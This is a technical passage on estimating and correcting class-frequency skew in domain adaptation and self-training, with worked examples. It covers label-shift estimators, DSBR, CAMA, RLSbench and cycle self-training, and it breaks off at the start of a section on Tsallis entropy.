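In the two-normal example, suppose the classes remain equally common but all target inputs shift right by 0.5. The class means are now −0.5 and 1.5, while the model's boundary is still at 0. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

| Estimator | Only class frequencies change | Only inputs change |
|---|---|---|
| True share of positives | 10% | 50% |
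| Classify and count | 22.7% | 62.1% |
| Inversion | 10.0% | 67.7% |
| EM | 10.0% | about 70% |

The model now catches 93.3% of the positives, but it also labels 30.9% of the negatives as positive, so counting overestimates the share of positives by 12 points. The inversion assumes the same error rates as in the source, so it treats the whole surplus as a change in class frequencies. Dividing by 0.683 then enlarges the error to almost 18 points. A larger target sample or a better-calibrated source model would not help, because both corrections would still rely on how the source data behaved.

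Inverting the confusion matrix can also leave badly skewed class counts almost unchanged. AlexNet made almost no errors on VisDA's renderings, so its source confusion matrix must have been close to the identity matrix. Correcting the predicted counts with the inverse of such a matrix changes them very little, even though the network misclassified most of the photographs.

### Two explanations for the same count

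A predicted share of 62.1% has more than one explanation.

| | True share of positives | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies changed | 67.7% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 62.1% |
| Inputs changed | 50.0% | 93.3% | 30.9% | 62.1% |

The problem grows with the number of classes. VisDA has twelve classes, so the predicted ratios provide 11 independent numbers for estimating 143 unknowns, 11 from the true ratios and 132 from a confusion matrix that may have changed.

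The full distribution of inputs or scores can sometimes rule out label shift. If the target contained 67.7% positives and each class had the same input distribution as in the source, the average input would be 0.35. In the shifted example it is 0.50, which is about three standard errors higher with 1,000 examples. Lipton and colleagues suggest a general test of this kind, which is to reweight the source data with the estimated ratios and check whether the result resembles the target.

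Failing the test is good evidence against label shift, but passing it doesn't prove the estimated ratios are correct, because two target domains with identical inputs can have different labels.

Estimating the target class ratios without labels requires an assumption about what stays the same between the source and target domains. González and colleagues compared estimators under several kinds of shift and found that methods robust to label shift were not necessarily robust to the other kinds. No method they tested was robust to every kind.

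*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the label shift assumption by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and letting only their frequencies change between source and target. For example, if trucks consist of vans and lorries, the typical truck looks different in a target with more lorries, even though lorries themselves look the same. The method could handle that change, but its assumption fails if the target contains trucks unlike any in the source.

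### Calibrating pseudo-labels with estimated ratios

Sun et al. tested Lipton et al.'s method on Tan et al.'s imbalanced version of Office-Home, where both image style and class frequencies change. Average per-class accuracy was 54.4% without adaptation and 44.3% with the method, which did worse than no adaptation in all six transfers.

This is consistent with wrong ratio estimates, but it doesn't measure their error. The standard version of the method retrains the model with more weight on the classes it estimates to be common in the target domain. Even correct weights could lower the score, because the score counts rare and common classes equally.

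Sun and colleagues' own method first brings the source and target features closer together for three passes through the data. It then counts only the target pseudo-labels with a confidence above 0.5 and uses the resulting ratios to adjust uncertain predictions. When an adjustment changes a label, the new label keeps the probability that the classifier originally gave that class, which limits the label's influence on training.

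The table gives average accuracy per class with and without the adjustment.

| Transfer | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art to product pictures | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| Sketches to paintings | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Paintings to sketches | 77.4% | 79.6% |

In all 18 transfers that Sun and colleagues tested, the pseudo-labels that the adjustment changed were more accurate after the change than before. This is good evidence that the estimated ratios were useful, but it doesn't show how accurate they were. Sun and colleagues plot the estimates and describe them as "generally close" to the true ratios, but don't give a distance.

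This estimate is still a form of classify and count. It relies on the confident labels having roughly the right class ratios after feature alignment. That can fail if the model is more confident about some classes than others, or if it labels a whole class as another.

### Setting detection thresholds from predicted ratios

Another way to estimate the ratios is to use a second model that may be less affected by the shift. Chapman, Dayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, used CLIP to estimate how often each kind of object occurs in unlabelled driving scenes:

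1. For every source image, compute CLIP's similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a truck", one for each class.
2. Fit two linear regressions that predict the objects in an image from these similarities. One predicts the number of objects in each class, and the other predicts their ratios.
3. Average the similarities over all target images, apply both regressions and combine the two sets of predicted ratios with a geometric mean.
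4. Square the predicted change from the source ratios, then rescale the results to sum to one.

For example, if a class makes up 10% of the source objects and the regressions predict 15%, the predicted change is a factor of 1.5. Squaring it gives 2.25, so the estimate before rescaling is 22.5%.

Each class then gets its own confidence threshold, chosen so that the pseudo-labels have the estimated ratios. For example, if 10,000 labels are kept and 5% of them should be bicycles, the bicycle threshold is the confidence of the 500th most confident bicycle detection. The total number of labels is the largest that keeps their average confidence at 0.6 or higher, so it grows as the detector becomes more confident.

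Chapman and colleagues adapted a detector from Cityscapes, a small collection of street scenes, to daytime images from the larger BDD100K. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged over classes.

| Number of pseudo-labels per image | Class ratios | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the source | Source | 30.3 |
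| Adjusted by confidence | Source | 35.4 |
| Adjusted by confidence | Predicted | 39.2 |
| Adjusted by confidence | True target ratios | 40.2 |

Replacing the source ratios with the predicted ratios gave nearly 80% of the improvement that the true ratios gave. Adjusting the number of labels helped even more. Even with the true ratios, the detector scored far below one trained on labelled target images, which scored 51.7. Having the right number of labels for each class doesn't ensure that the detector assigns them to the right objects.

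The method assumes that CLIP's similarities relate to the class ratios in the same way in source and target. Chapman and colleagues found that this was only partly true. The constants in their regressions differed between datasets, and the predicted changes were consistently too small. Squaring the predicted changes usually made the estimates much more accurate, across 12 pairs of driving datasets and seven splits of a video recorded over nine months. But they justified this heuristic by comparing predictions with true target ratios, so it might overcorrect on other kinds of data.

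## Rebalancing pseudo-labels and predictions during adaptation

Self-training can also correct class skew during adaptation, before it carries over into the next round. A correction can adjust the model's scores, the weight of each example in the loss, or how often each example is sampled. It needs target class ratios, and the wrong ratios can do more harm than the original skew.

The total variation distance between the predicted class ratios and the true ratios $\pi$ never exceeds the error rate. If a correction forces the predicted ratios to equal some chosen ratios $\rho$, the error rate is therefore at least $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho,\pi)$. Forcing 50/50 predictions on a 90/10 target guarantees an error rate of at least 40%, however good the model is. In the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions, a model trained on a 50/50 source mislabels 15.9% of a 90/10 target. To split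 its predictions evenly, its boundary would have to move from 0 to −0.87, and it would then mislabel 40.6%.

Most methods push predictions towards their chosen ratios without requiring an exact match, so the damage is usually smaller. The table lists the corrections in this section.

| Correction | Where it acts | Class ratios it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution alignment | Predicted probabilities | Usually the source ratios |
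| Running score adjustment with margins | Scores and loss | Uniform |
| Diversity term | Loss on the average prediction | Uniform |
| DSBR | Loss weight of each example | Equal influence for each predicted class |
| CAMA | Loss on the average prediction | An estimate that stays close to uniform |
| Two-step correction | Sampling, then final probabilities | Uniform in training, then estimated |

### Distribution alignment

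Distribution alignment comes from ReMixMatch, a 2019 method for learning from few labels. It changes each prediction before the prediction becomes a pseudo-label:

1. Keep a running average $\bar r$ of the model's predicted probabilities on recent unlabelled batches.
2. Multiply the probability of each class $k$ by $\rho_k/\bar r_k$, where $\rho$ are the desired class ratios.
3. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.

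As a formula, a prediction $q$ becomes

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k\,\rho_k/\bar r_k}{\sum_j q_j\,\rho_j/\bar r_j}.$$

Suppose the predictions average 68% cars, 24% buses and 8% trucks, and the desired proportions are 50%, 30% and 20%. Rebalancing changes one image's probabilities from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.27, 0.18 and 0.55, so its label changes from "car" to "truck".

The formula resembles the correction for label shift, but it divides by the model's average prediction on the target instead of the source class frequencies. It can therefore reduce skew caused by a change in the inputs if $\rho$ is correct. The next table shows the results of applying it once to the two-normal model trained on a 50/50 source, with $\rho$ set to the source ratios. In the first case all inputs shift right by 0.5, and in the second only the class frequencies change.

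| | Inputs shift, target 50% positive | Frequencies change, target 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive before | 62.1% | 22.7% |
| Labelled positive after | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Error rate before | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Error rate after | 16.8% | 27.6% |

Distribution alignment removes almost half of the skew when the target has the same class ratios as the source. When the ratios differ, it adds to the skew, because the formula corrects a real scarcity of positives as if it were model bias. Wang and colleagues also object that alignment needs either the true target ratios or a target with the same distribution as the source.

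### Running score adjustment and margins

In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed a correction that requires no class ratios as input. It keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the predicted probabilities, starting from equal values, and uses it twice. When the model labels an image, the method lowers the scores of classes with a high average:

$$\tilde z_k=z_k-\lambda\ln\hat p_k,\qquad \hat p\leftarrow m\,\hat p+(1-m)\,\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i .$$

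Here $B$ is the number of unlabelled images in the batch, $m$ sets how slowly the average changes, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, 0.5 by default. In their pseudocode, the average is of the corrected predictions, so the correction weakens as those predictions become more even.

When the model then trains on the label $\hat y$, the loss adds the same terms back:

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{z_{\hat y}+\lambda\ln\hat p_{\hat y}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+\lambda\ln\hat p_k}} .$$

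Suppose $\hat p$ is 0.68 for cars and 0.08 for trucks. With $\lambda=0.5$, the two terms differ by $0.5\ln(0.68/0.08)=1.07$. The labelling step chooses "truck" over "car" if the truck score is less than 1.07 behind. The loss adds 1.07 to the car score relative to the truck score, so the model has to learn a truck score that is higher by this amount, called the margin, to reach the same loss. The addition no longer applies after training, so the remaining scores favour cars less.

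Wang and colleagues added the two parts to FixMatch one at a time. The largest class in the imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 had 100 times as many images as the smallest, and 30% of all images had labels.

| | CIFAR-10, four labels per class | Imbalanced CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 86.1% | 73.5% |
| With score adjustment | 93.3% | 79.6% |
| With score adjustment and margins | 94.6% | 80.6% |

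The score adjustment accounts for most of the gain. On the imbalanced data, its strength $\lambda$ made little difference between 0.25 and 1, where every tested value gave an accuracy between 79.5% and 80.6%, but $\lambda=2$ lowered accuracy to 77.7%.

The result for CLIP is the most relevant to domain shift. CLIP alone correctly classified 59.6% of ImageNet's validation images. Ordinary FixMatch training on CLIP's confident labels reduced this to 55.7%, while training with the correction raised it to 68.3%. On EuroSAT, whose satellite images look very different from typical web photographs, training with the correction improved on CLIP's accuracy by 25.7 points.

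The method runs without the true class ratios, and Wang and colleagues describe it as independent of them. However, it always favours the classes that the model predicts less often, whether or not those classes are really rare. Subtracting $\lambda\ln\hat p_k$ from a score has the same effect as dividing the probability by $\hat p_k^{\lambda}$, so with $\lambda=1$ the first step is distribution alignment towards uniform ratios.

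Their experiments favour that aim because CIFAR-10's test images are evenly divided between classes, so a balanced classifier scores well even if its unlabelled training data were imbalanced. They also varied the imbalance of the unlabelled images while keeping the largest labelled class 200 times the size of the smallest. The correction raised accuracy from 62.3% to 71.4% when the unlabelled images had the same imbalance, and from 72.1% to 83.5% when they were balanced. They did not test a balanced source with an imbalanced target, where a uniform aim is most likely to fail.

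### Rewarding diverse average predictions

A diversity term acts on the loss of a whole batch. Entropy minimization lowers the entropy of each prediction, and nothing in that loss keeps all the predictions from becoming the same class. Adding a reward for the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ changes this. The two parts together form the mutual information between the images and their predicted classes, which training maximises:

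$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i).$$

Suppose a model labels half a batch as cats and half as dogs, each with 99% confidence. The average prediction is 50/50 and has an entropy of 0.693, while each single prediction has an entropy of 0.056, so $I$ is the difference, 0.637. If the model labels every image as a cat with 99% confidence, both entropies are 0.056 and $I$ is zero, so maximizing $I$ does not reward collapse to a single class.

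The entropy of the average prediction is highest when all $K$ classes are equally likely, so the diversity term pushes predictions towards uniform class ratios. On a 90/10 target, fully confident and correct predictions give $I=0.325$. Fully confident predictions split 50/50 give $I=0.693$, although at least 40% of them must be wrong. The 50/50 split therefore scores better on the objective, though training may never reach it because well-separated clusters are hard to break up.

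Kang and Guo point out another weakness, which appears when corruption makes all image features similar. If every image in a batch gets the same prediction, the mutual information $I$ is zero whether that prediction is 50/50 or 99/1, so it does not discourage collapse when the risk is greatest.

### Dividing the loss by predicted class frequency

Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), by Nielen and colleagues, leaves the scores alone and changes how much each example counts. It multiplies the entropy of an example with predicted class $\hat y$ by

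$$w(\hat y)=\frac{1}{K\,\hat P(\hat y)},$$

where $\hat P(k)$ is the recent share of predictions that went to class $k$.

At hospital 5 the unadapted tissue model labelled 85% of patches as normal and 15% as tumour. With two classes, the weights are

$$w(\text{normal})=\frac{1}{2\times0.85}=0.59,\qquad w(\text{tumour})=\frac{1}{2\times0.15}=3.33 .$$

Each tumour prediction counts 5.7 times as much as each normal one. Both classes have the same total weight, $0.85\times0.59=0.15\times3.33=0.5$, and so the same influence on the update.

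DSBR estimates the shares with a running average, $\hat P\leftarrow\alpha\hat P+(1-\alpha)\times$ (share in the current batch), starting from $1/K$ with $\alpha=0.9$. The weights therefore take effect gradually. If every batch had an 85/15 split, the weights would go from 0.93 and 1.08 after the first batch to 0.69 and 1.84 after the tenth.

Giving the predicted classes equal influence can reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier one-dimensional example, entropy minimization collapsed after a drift of 2.5 because the examples were denser just left of the boundary than just right of it, by about 1.6 to 1 at a distance of 0.5. The model labels 84.6% of the examples as A, so DSBR gives each B prediction 5.5 times the weight of an A prediction. This weighting more than offsets the difference in density, so the boundary moves left into the gap between the clusters.

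Equal influence is also a weaker requirement than equal predictions. If a target domain with a 90/10 class split forms two well-separated clusters with the boundary halfway between them, their weighted pushes on the boundary cancel, and the predictions can stay at 90/10. The 40% minimum error therefore does not directly apply to DSBR. But when the classes overlap, extra weight on the rarer prediction can move the boundary too far.

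Nielen and colleagues compared DSBR with Tent, which minimizes entropy, and with other methods on four medical datasets. The table gives a ResNet's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on each class.

| Dataset | Unadapted | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in four organs | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Mammograms | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Lymph nodes from five hospitals | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
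| Brain scans | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

DSBR gained 4.2 points on average, and Tent gained 0.8. With a vision transformer, DSBR gained 2.6 points on average but lost 0.7 on the brain scans. Nielen and colleagues attribute the poor results there to a weak source model trained on few examples.

Most of the improvement seems to come from better-placed boundaries, which fits a method that corrects skew. DSBR raised the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the boundary, by only 0.2 points on average for either network. DSBR's predicted ratios also ended closer to the true ones than Tent's did for eight of the ten suppressed ImageNet classes mentioned earlier. Tent's were closer for one class, and the two methods tied on the other.

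The running average is essential when batches are small. With one image per batch and no running average, the predicted class always has a share of 100%, so every example gets the same weight, $1/K$, and DSBR becomes ordinary Tent. For the two-class tissue images, batches of four or more worked without a running average, but for ImageNet's 1,000 classes it was necessary at every batch size tested, up to 128.

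### CAMA's reference built from ranks

CAMA, Kang and Guo's method for image–text models, aligns the average prediction with class ratios that it estimates from the target. Averaging the model's probabilities would copy their skew into the estimate, so CAMA uses only the order in which the model ranks the classes. It works as follows:

1. Run the unadapted model on the first few batches. For each image, give each class a weight of one divided by its rank, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
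2. Average these weights over the images to get a score $s_k$ for each class.
3. Turn the scores into reference ratios $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}_k\propto(s_k+0.05)^{0.1}$.
4. Adapt the model by minimizing the loss below on every batch.

$$L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\lambda\sum_k\bar p_k\ln\frac{\bar p_k}{\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}_k}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. To choose $\lambda$, CAMA divides the size of the gradient of the first term by that of the second, so that both pull on the model with similar strength. If this ratio is $\lambda_0$, the final weight is

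$$\lambda=1+(\lambda_0-1)\,\frac{B}{B+K-1},$$

with a minimum of 1. The fraction reduces the push when a batch is too small to show the ratios of $K$ classes. It is 0.96 for 200 images and ten classes but only 0.06 for 64 images and 1,000 classes.

With a uniform reference, the divergence is $\ln K-H(\bar p)$, so $\lambda=0$ gives plain entropy minimization and $\lambda=1$ gives the mutual information objective. If all images get the same prediction $p$, the loss becomes $(1-\lambda)H(p)+\lambda\ln K$. Collapsing onto one class minimizes this loss when $\lambda<1$, but when $\lambda>1$ the best prediction spreads over all classes. Kang and Guo prove more generally that, for any $\lambda>1$ and any reference without zeros, every class keeps some probability at the optimum.

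The table gives accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Benchmark | Unadapted | Tent | Best other method | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.2% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.8% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.5% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 34.9% |

On the four CIFAR-10 corruptions where Tent collapsed, the most-predicted class made up 12.6% of CAMA's predictions, close to the true share of 10%. CAMA had the highest accuracy in 20 of 21 model-benchmark combinations. Preventing collapse accounted for only part of the gain. When Kang and Guo removed the mutual information term and kept the alignment, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 79.5% to 65.4%.

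They also replaced the reference with the true class ratios, which changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on each benchmark. Using the average of the model's probabilities as the reference cut accuracy to 68.0% on CIFAR-10-C. They conclude that the rank-based reference works as an estimate of the class ratios, but the test can't establish this because the benchmark classes are equally common or nearly so, and the exponent of 0.1 keeps every reference close to uniform. With ten classes, even a class that ranks first for every image gets only 1.17 times the reference share of a class that always ranks last.

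On a target with a 90/10 class split, a model that labels every example correctly would produce a reference of about 51/49. To match that reference exactly, the model would have to mislabel at least 39% of the examples. CAMA's success is therefore good evidence for aiming for near-uniform predictions on balanced targets, but almost none about imbalanced ones.

### Imbalanced and time-correlated streams

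A deployed model often receives similar images in succession, so a few classes can dominate a batch even if the whole stream is balanced. Nielen and colleagues used ImageNet-C to simulate an extreme case in which a single class dominates each batch. They tested two values of $\alpha$, which sets how long earlier batches influence the running average.

| Network and stream | Unadapted | Tent | DSBR, $\alpha=0.9$ | DSBR, $\alpha=0.99$ |
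|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 31.4% | 32.2% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, one class per batch | 31.4% | 30.3% | 38.2% | 46.8% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 39.8% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Vision transformer, one class per batch | 39.8% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 56.2% |

With $\alpha=0.9$, the average reflects roughly the last ten batches. When many samples of one class arrive together, that class looks over-predicted, and DSBR reduces its weight even if the predictions are right. On the transformer, this removed nearly all of DSBR's benefit and left it well behind Tent. The longer memory helped, but its length has to suit the stream, and a practitioner without labels may not know how long the runs of one class will be. Nielen and colleagues note that their estimate may deteriorate on streams with such runs and with very small batches.

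No method did best in all of these tests. On the one-class batches, ROID, an earlier method that combines several safeguards, reached 86.4% with the transformer but only 2.7% with the ResNet.

Nielen and colleagues also ran a separate test with severe class imbalance. With the transformer, balanced accuracy was 39.8% without adaptation, 45.7% with Tent, 54.0% with DSBR and 56.1% with ROID. DSBR still helped, but balanced accuracy can be high even when a correction predicts rare classes too often. In the two-normal example with a 90/10 target, a boundary at 0 has a balanced accuracy of 84.1% but predicts more than twice as many positives as there are. The boundary with the fewest errors, at 1.10, has a balanced accuracy of only 72.1%. The test therefore doesn't show whether DSBR's predicted class ratios were right.

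CAMA's alignment has a similar difficulty with correlated streams. If there are ten classes and all the images in a batch belong to the same one, matching uniform ratios would mislabel at least 90% of them. Kang and Guo address this by keeping a buffer of 600 past images and adding as many as 200 of them to each batch of 200. The table gives accuracy for CLIP on streams with mild and strong correlation.

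| | CIFAR-10-C, mild | CIFAR-10-C, strong | CIFAR-100-C, mild | CIFAR-100-C, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 60.8% | 56.0% | 48.7% | 46.6% |
| CAMA with buffer | 74.6% | 67.2% | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| Best other method, with or without buffer | 72.1% | 65.8% | 44.2% | 43.9% |

Without the buffer, CAMA fell below the unadapted model's 61.2% on CIFAR-10-C. The buffer largely solved the problem because these streams are balanced overall, so older images restore the missing classes. It would not help if some classes were rare throughout the stream.

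### RLSbench

In 2023 Garg and colleagues ran a much broader test of targets with unequal classes. Their benchmark, RLSbench, combines 14 datasets: eleven of images, two of tabular records and one of online comments. These give 56 pairs of source and target domains, including some where the inputs within each class do not change.

For each pair, they kept the source class frequencies and resampled the target. They drew the new target ratios from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions, with parameters $\alpha\,\pi^0_k$, where $\pi^0_k$ is the original ratio of class $k$. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more extreme ratios. With two equally common classes, the standard deviation of a class's share is 15 percentage points at $\alpha=10$ and 41 at $\alpha=0.5$. They used the original ratios and four values of $\alpha$, each with two random seeds, which turned the 56 pairs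 into 560.

Garg and colleagues trained more than 30,000 models with 13 adaptation methods covering feature matching, self-training and test-time adaptation. They chose settings and stopping points using held-out source data, without target labels. Many earlier studies gave their methods an advantage by selecting the best result on the target. The choice of stopping point alone changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

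When the class ratios changed little or not at all, most methods beat a model trained only on the source. They lost this advantage as the change grew, and at $\alpha=0.5$ they usually did worse than the source-only model. The exception on images was Noisy Student, a self-training method that trains each new model on distorted images with the previous model's labels. On the comments, DANN got worse, while plain pseudo-labelling and CDANN, a version of DANN that also uses the predicted classes, were less sensitive to the change.

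Under severe shifts, even methods designed for changing class frequencies often did worse than no adaptation. One was the reweighted version of DANN by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, although it improved on ordinary DANN. Another was SENTRY, a self-training method that already balances the target data by its pseudo-labels.

### Balance during training, reweight afterwards

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

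1. Resample the labelled source so that all classes are equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, label the target with the current model and resample it so that all predicted classes are equally common.
3. Train on both samples with the chosen adaptation method, and repeat step 2 until training ends.
4. Estimate the true target ratios from the final model's predictions, with one of the standard estimators.
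5. Multiply the model's class probabilities by these estimates and rescale them to sum to one.

Balanced sampling before training keeps a difference in class frequencies between domains from interfering with what the model learns. For example, feature matching no longer has to merge a class that is common in one domain with a different class that is common in the other. But a model trained on balanced data predicts as though the target were balanced, which gives 15.9% errors instead of 7.0% on the 90/10 target. Reweighting the predictions after training corrects this by moving the decision boundary to suit the real frequencies. Both steps are needed because reweighting can't repair features that training has already merged.

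How well balancing by predicted class works depends on how accurate the predictions are. At hospital 5, at least 42% of the "normal" labels were wrong. If all the "tumour" labels were right, resampling to equal predicted classes would produce a sample in which about 71% of the patches show tumours, even though the target data were already balanced. Repeating the resampling before each pass helps only if the labels improve during training.

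In practice, the two corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy under large changes in class frequency, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the frequencies stayed the same. These scores count every target example once, so they do penalise a model that predicts a rare class too often. The results varied with the method and the kind of data:

- Resampling made no significant difference under small changes but usually helped every method under larger ones.
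- Reweighting slightly hurt Noisy Student, Tent and BN-adapt on images when class frequencies changed little or not at all. BN-adapt only recomputes a network's normalisation statistics on the target. The harm disappeared where the images themselves had changed only mildly, as between the hospitals in the tissue data.
- With both corrections, FixMatch did best overall on images and CDANN on tabular data. On the comments, the best choice was a source-only model with reweighting and no adaptation at all.
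- At $\alpha=0.5$, BN-adapt and Tent with both corrections often beat all other methods on images, although they are among the cheapest to run.

The result for text comes from one dataset, so it may not apply to other language tasks. The baseline is also a source-only model without reweighting, so part of the reported advantage may come from reweighting, which needs no adaptation.

The reweighting step relies on ratio estimators that assume label shift, which does not hold for most of the 56 pairs. Reweighting worked better after adaptation, probably because adaptation had already reduced the effect of the changed inputs. On images, and on tabular data under severe shifts, adapted models gave more accurate ratio estimates than source-only models, and reweighting then improved accuracy further. On the comments, the source-only model's estimates were often slightly better. Garg and colleagues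 also found that the corrected models were still less accurate than they would have been with the true target ratios.

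## Checking pseudo-labels against the source data

Cycle self-training, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests the pseudo-labels on the source data, where we know the true labels, instead of setting class ratios. If the pseudo-labels are right, a classifier trained only on them should also work on the source images.

Suppose a model labels hardly any target trucks as "truck". A classifier trained on these pseudo-labels learns almost nothing about trucks, so it misclassifies the source trucks. The resulting increase in source loss can reveal the missing class without anyone having to specify how common trucks are in the target.

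The test is older than cycle self-training. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes "reverse validation", which labels the target data with one classifier, trains a second classifier on those labels and measures its error on held-out source examples. Researchers use the result to choose a method's settings. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) objects that this doubles the training time but produces only one usable model. For the same reason, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, left a similar test from 2010 out of their experiments on deep networks. Cycle self-training refits only the last layer, so the test is fast enough to run at every training step.

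### One iteration

The network has one feature extractor $\phi$ and two linear classifiers, called heads. The source head $\theta_s$ learns from the true source labels, and the target head $\theta_t$ learns only from pseudo-labels. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Label a batch of target images with the source head.
2. Fit the target head to these pseudo-labels, using the features of the same images.
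3. Apply the target head to labelled source images and compute its loss.
4. Take one gradient step on the feature extractor to reduce this loss and the source head's own loss on the source. Update the source head to reduce only its own loss.

The next iteration fits a new target head. With $L_s$ for the loss on the source, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_s,\phi}\;L_s(\theta_s,\phi)+L_s\big(\hat\theta_t(\phi),\phi\big),\qquad \hat\theta_t(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac1{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\ell\big(f_{\theta,\phi}(x^t_j),\hat y_j\big).$$

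This is a two-level problem because the outer minimization contains the solution of the inner one. Changing the features also changes the best target head, so the gradient has to include that effect.

With cross-entropy, the inner problem has no closed solution. Training would have to run many small steps to fit the target head and then differentiate through all of them, which is slow and can be unstable. Liu and colleagues therefore use squared error for the inner fit. If $H$ holds the features of the target images, one row per image, and $Y$ holds their pseudo-labels as one-hot rows, the solution is a formula:

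$$\hat\theta_t=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top Y .$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse defined when a batch has fewer images than features. Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate this formula, so an iteration takes about as long as training two heads side by side. Fitting the head on a single batch is an approximation, but it seems good enough. In the published version of the paper, Liu and colleagues got 79.9% accuracy on VisDA with batches of 32 images and 79.0% with batches of 256.

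The gradient does not pass through the pseudo-labels, since a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the highest-scoring class the same. The test can therefore correct labels only indirectly, by changing the features, after which the source head may label the target data differently.

### Exposing a misleading feature

In the earlier constructed example, the true label is $x_1^2-x_2^2$, and a network that uses $x_3$ instead of $x_2$ predicts every source label correctly but labels every target input 0. The table shows what the target head learns from each pair of features.

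| Features | Pairs found in the target | Pseudo-labels | Target head | Squared error on the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2,\;x_3^2$ | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0, 0 | Always 0 | 0.18 |
| $x_1^2,\;x_2^2$ | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 1, −1, 0 | $x_1^2-x_2^2$ | 0 |

With the misleading feature, the two values are always equal in the target. A target head with weights $a$ and $b$ fits the labels whenever $a+b=0$, and the smallest such weights are $a=b=0$. This head also predicts 0 for every source input, but 18% of the source labels are 1 or −1. Each of those adds a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error on the source is 0.18.

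With the correct feature, all four pairs occur in the target, and only the weights 1 and −1 fit their labels. The target head then equals the source head and makes no errors on the source, so the objective favours the correct feature. The argument fails only if the target sample lacks one of the four pairs, which happens with probability at most $4(3/4)^{n_t}$, or about 1.3% with 20 examples.

Liu and colleagues also prove that matching the feature distributions selects the wrong feature here, because the total variation distance between source and target features is smaller with the misleading feature (0.49) than with the correct one (0.56).

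The result depends on choosing the smallest weights. The source head has weights 1 and −1, which also satisfy $a+b=0$, so it fits the all-zero labels as well as the zero head does. If the inner fit had returned those weights, the test would not have detected a problem. The proof also concerns only the best solution of the objective, so it does not show that gradient steps would lead from the wrong feature to the right one.

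### Errors that pass the test

The source head always reproduces its own pseudo-labels, so the test can detect a problem only if the inner fit produces a different rule. When clusters drift past a fixed boundary, the two rules may be nearly the same.

When both clusters drift left by 1.5 in the one-dimensional example, 15.4% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A least-squares fit to these labels puts the target head's boundary at −0.61 instead of 0. On the source data, this head has an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 2.3% for the source head. The test detects the drift, but the increase in error is small given how many pseudo-labels are wrong.

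The test cannot detect a complete swap between classes. If target cars have the features of source trucks, and target trucks have those of source cars, every pseudo-label is wrong, but the target head still learns the source rule and passes the test perfectly.

### The error bound

Liu and colleagues prove that the source head's error rate on the target is at most the sum of four terms:

- the target head's error rate on the source
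- the share of target examples on which the two heads disagree
- twice a constant $q$, which is small if each class is well connected
- the share of inputs for which a small change can alter the target head's prediction, divided by $q$ or by a second constant of the same kind, whichever is smaller.

The constants come from an "expansion" assumption about a pool containing equal parts source and target examples of one class. Any group that makes up more than a share $q$ of the pool, but less than half, must have enough close neighbours outside the group. If the target head recognised rendered cars but not photographed ones, its predictions would then have to change between close neighbours somewhere in the class. A stable classifier's predictions rarely do that, so its error on each class must be similar in both domains. The assumption rules out the swap because it requires target cars to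 lie near source cars.

The last term can dominate the bound. Suppose the target head has a 3% error rate on the source, the heads disagree on 2% of the target, both constants are 0.01, and 0.1% of inputs have unstable predictions. The bound is then $3+2+2+10=17\%$. On VisDA, expansion would also require small steps that connect renderings to photographs, a demanding condition that is hard to check.

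The theorem assumes that classes don't overlap and that source and target have equal class ratios, so it doesn't cover label shift. Liu and colleagues say that the same techniques work if the frequency ratios between the domains are bounded, but they don't state the resulting bound, which would have to be weaker. If a class makes up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, a head that always misses it can have an error rate of only 5% on the source but at least 50% on the target.

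Label shift can also make correct labels look bad. In the example of two overlapping normal distributions, the best classifier for a 90/10 target mislabels 27.9% of a 50/50 source, while the best classifier for the source mislabels 15.9%. The method doesn't set class ratios, but where classes overlap, its test still favours a target head suited to the source ratios.

### Tsallis entropy

The full method also minimizes the Tsallis entropy of the source head's predictions on the target. For class probabilities $p_k$ and a parameter $\alpha$, this is

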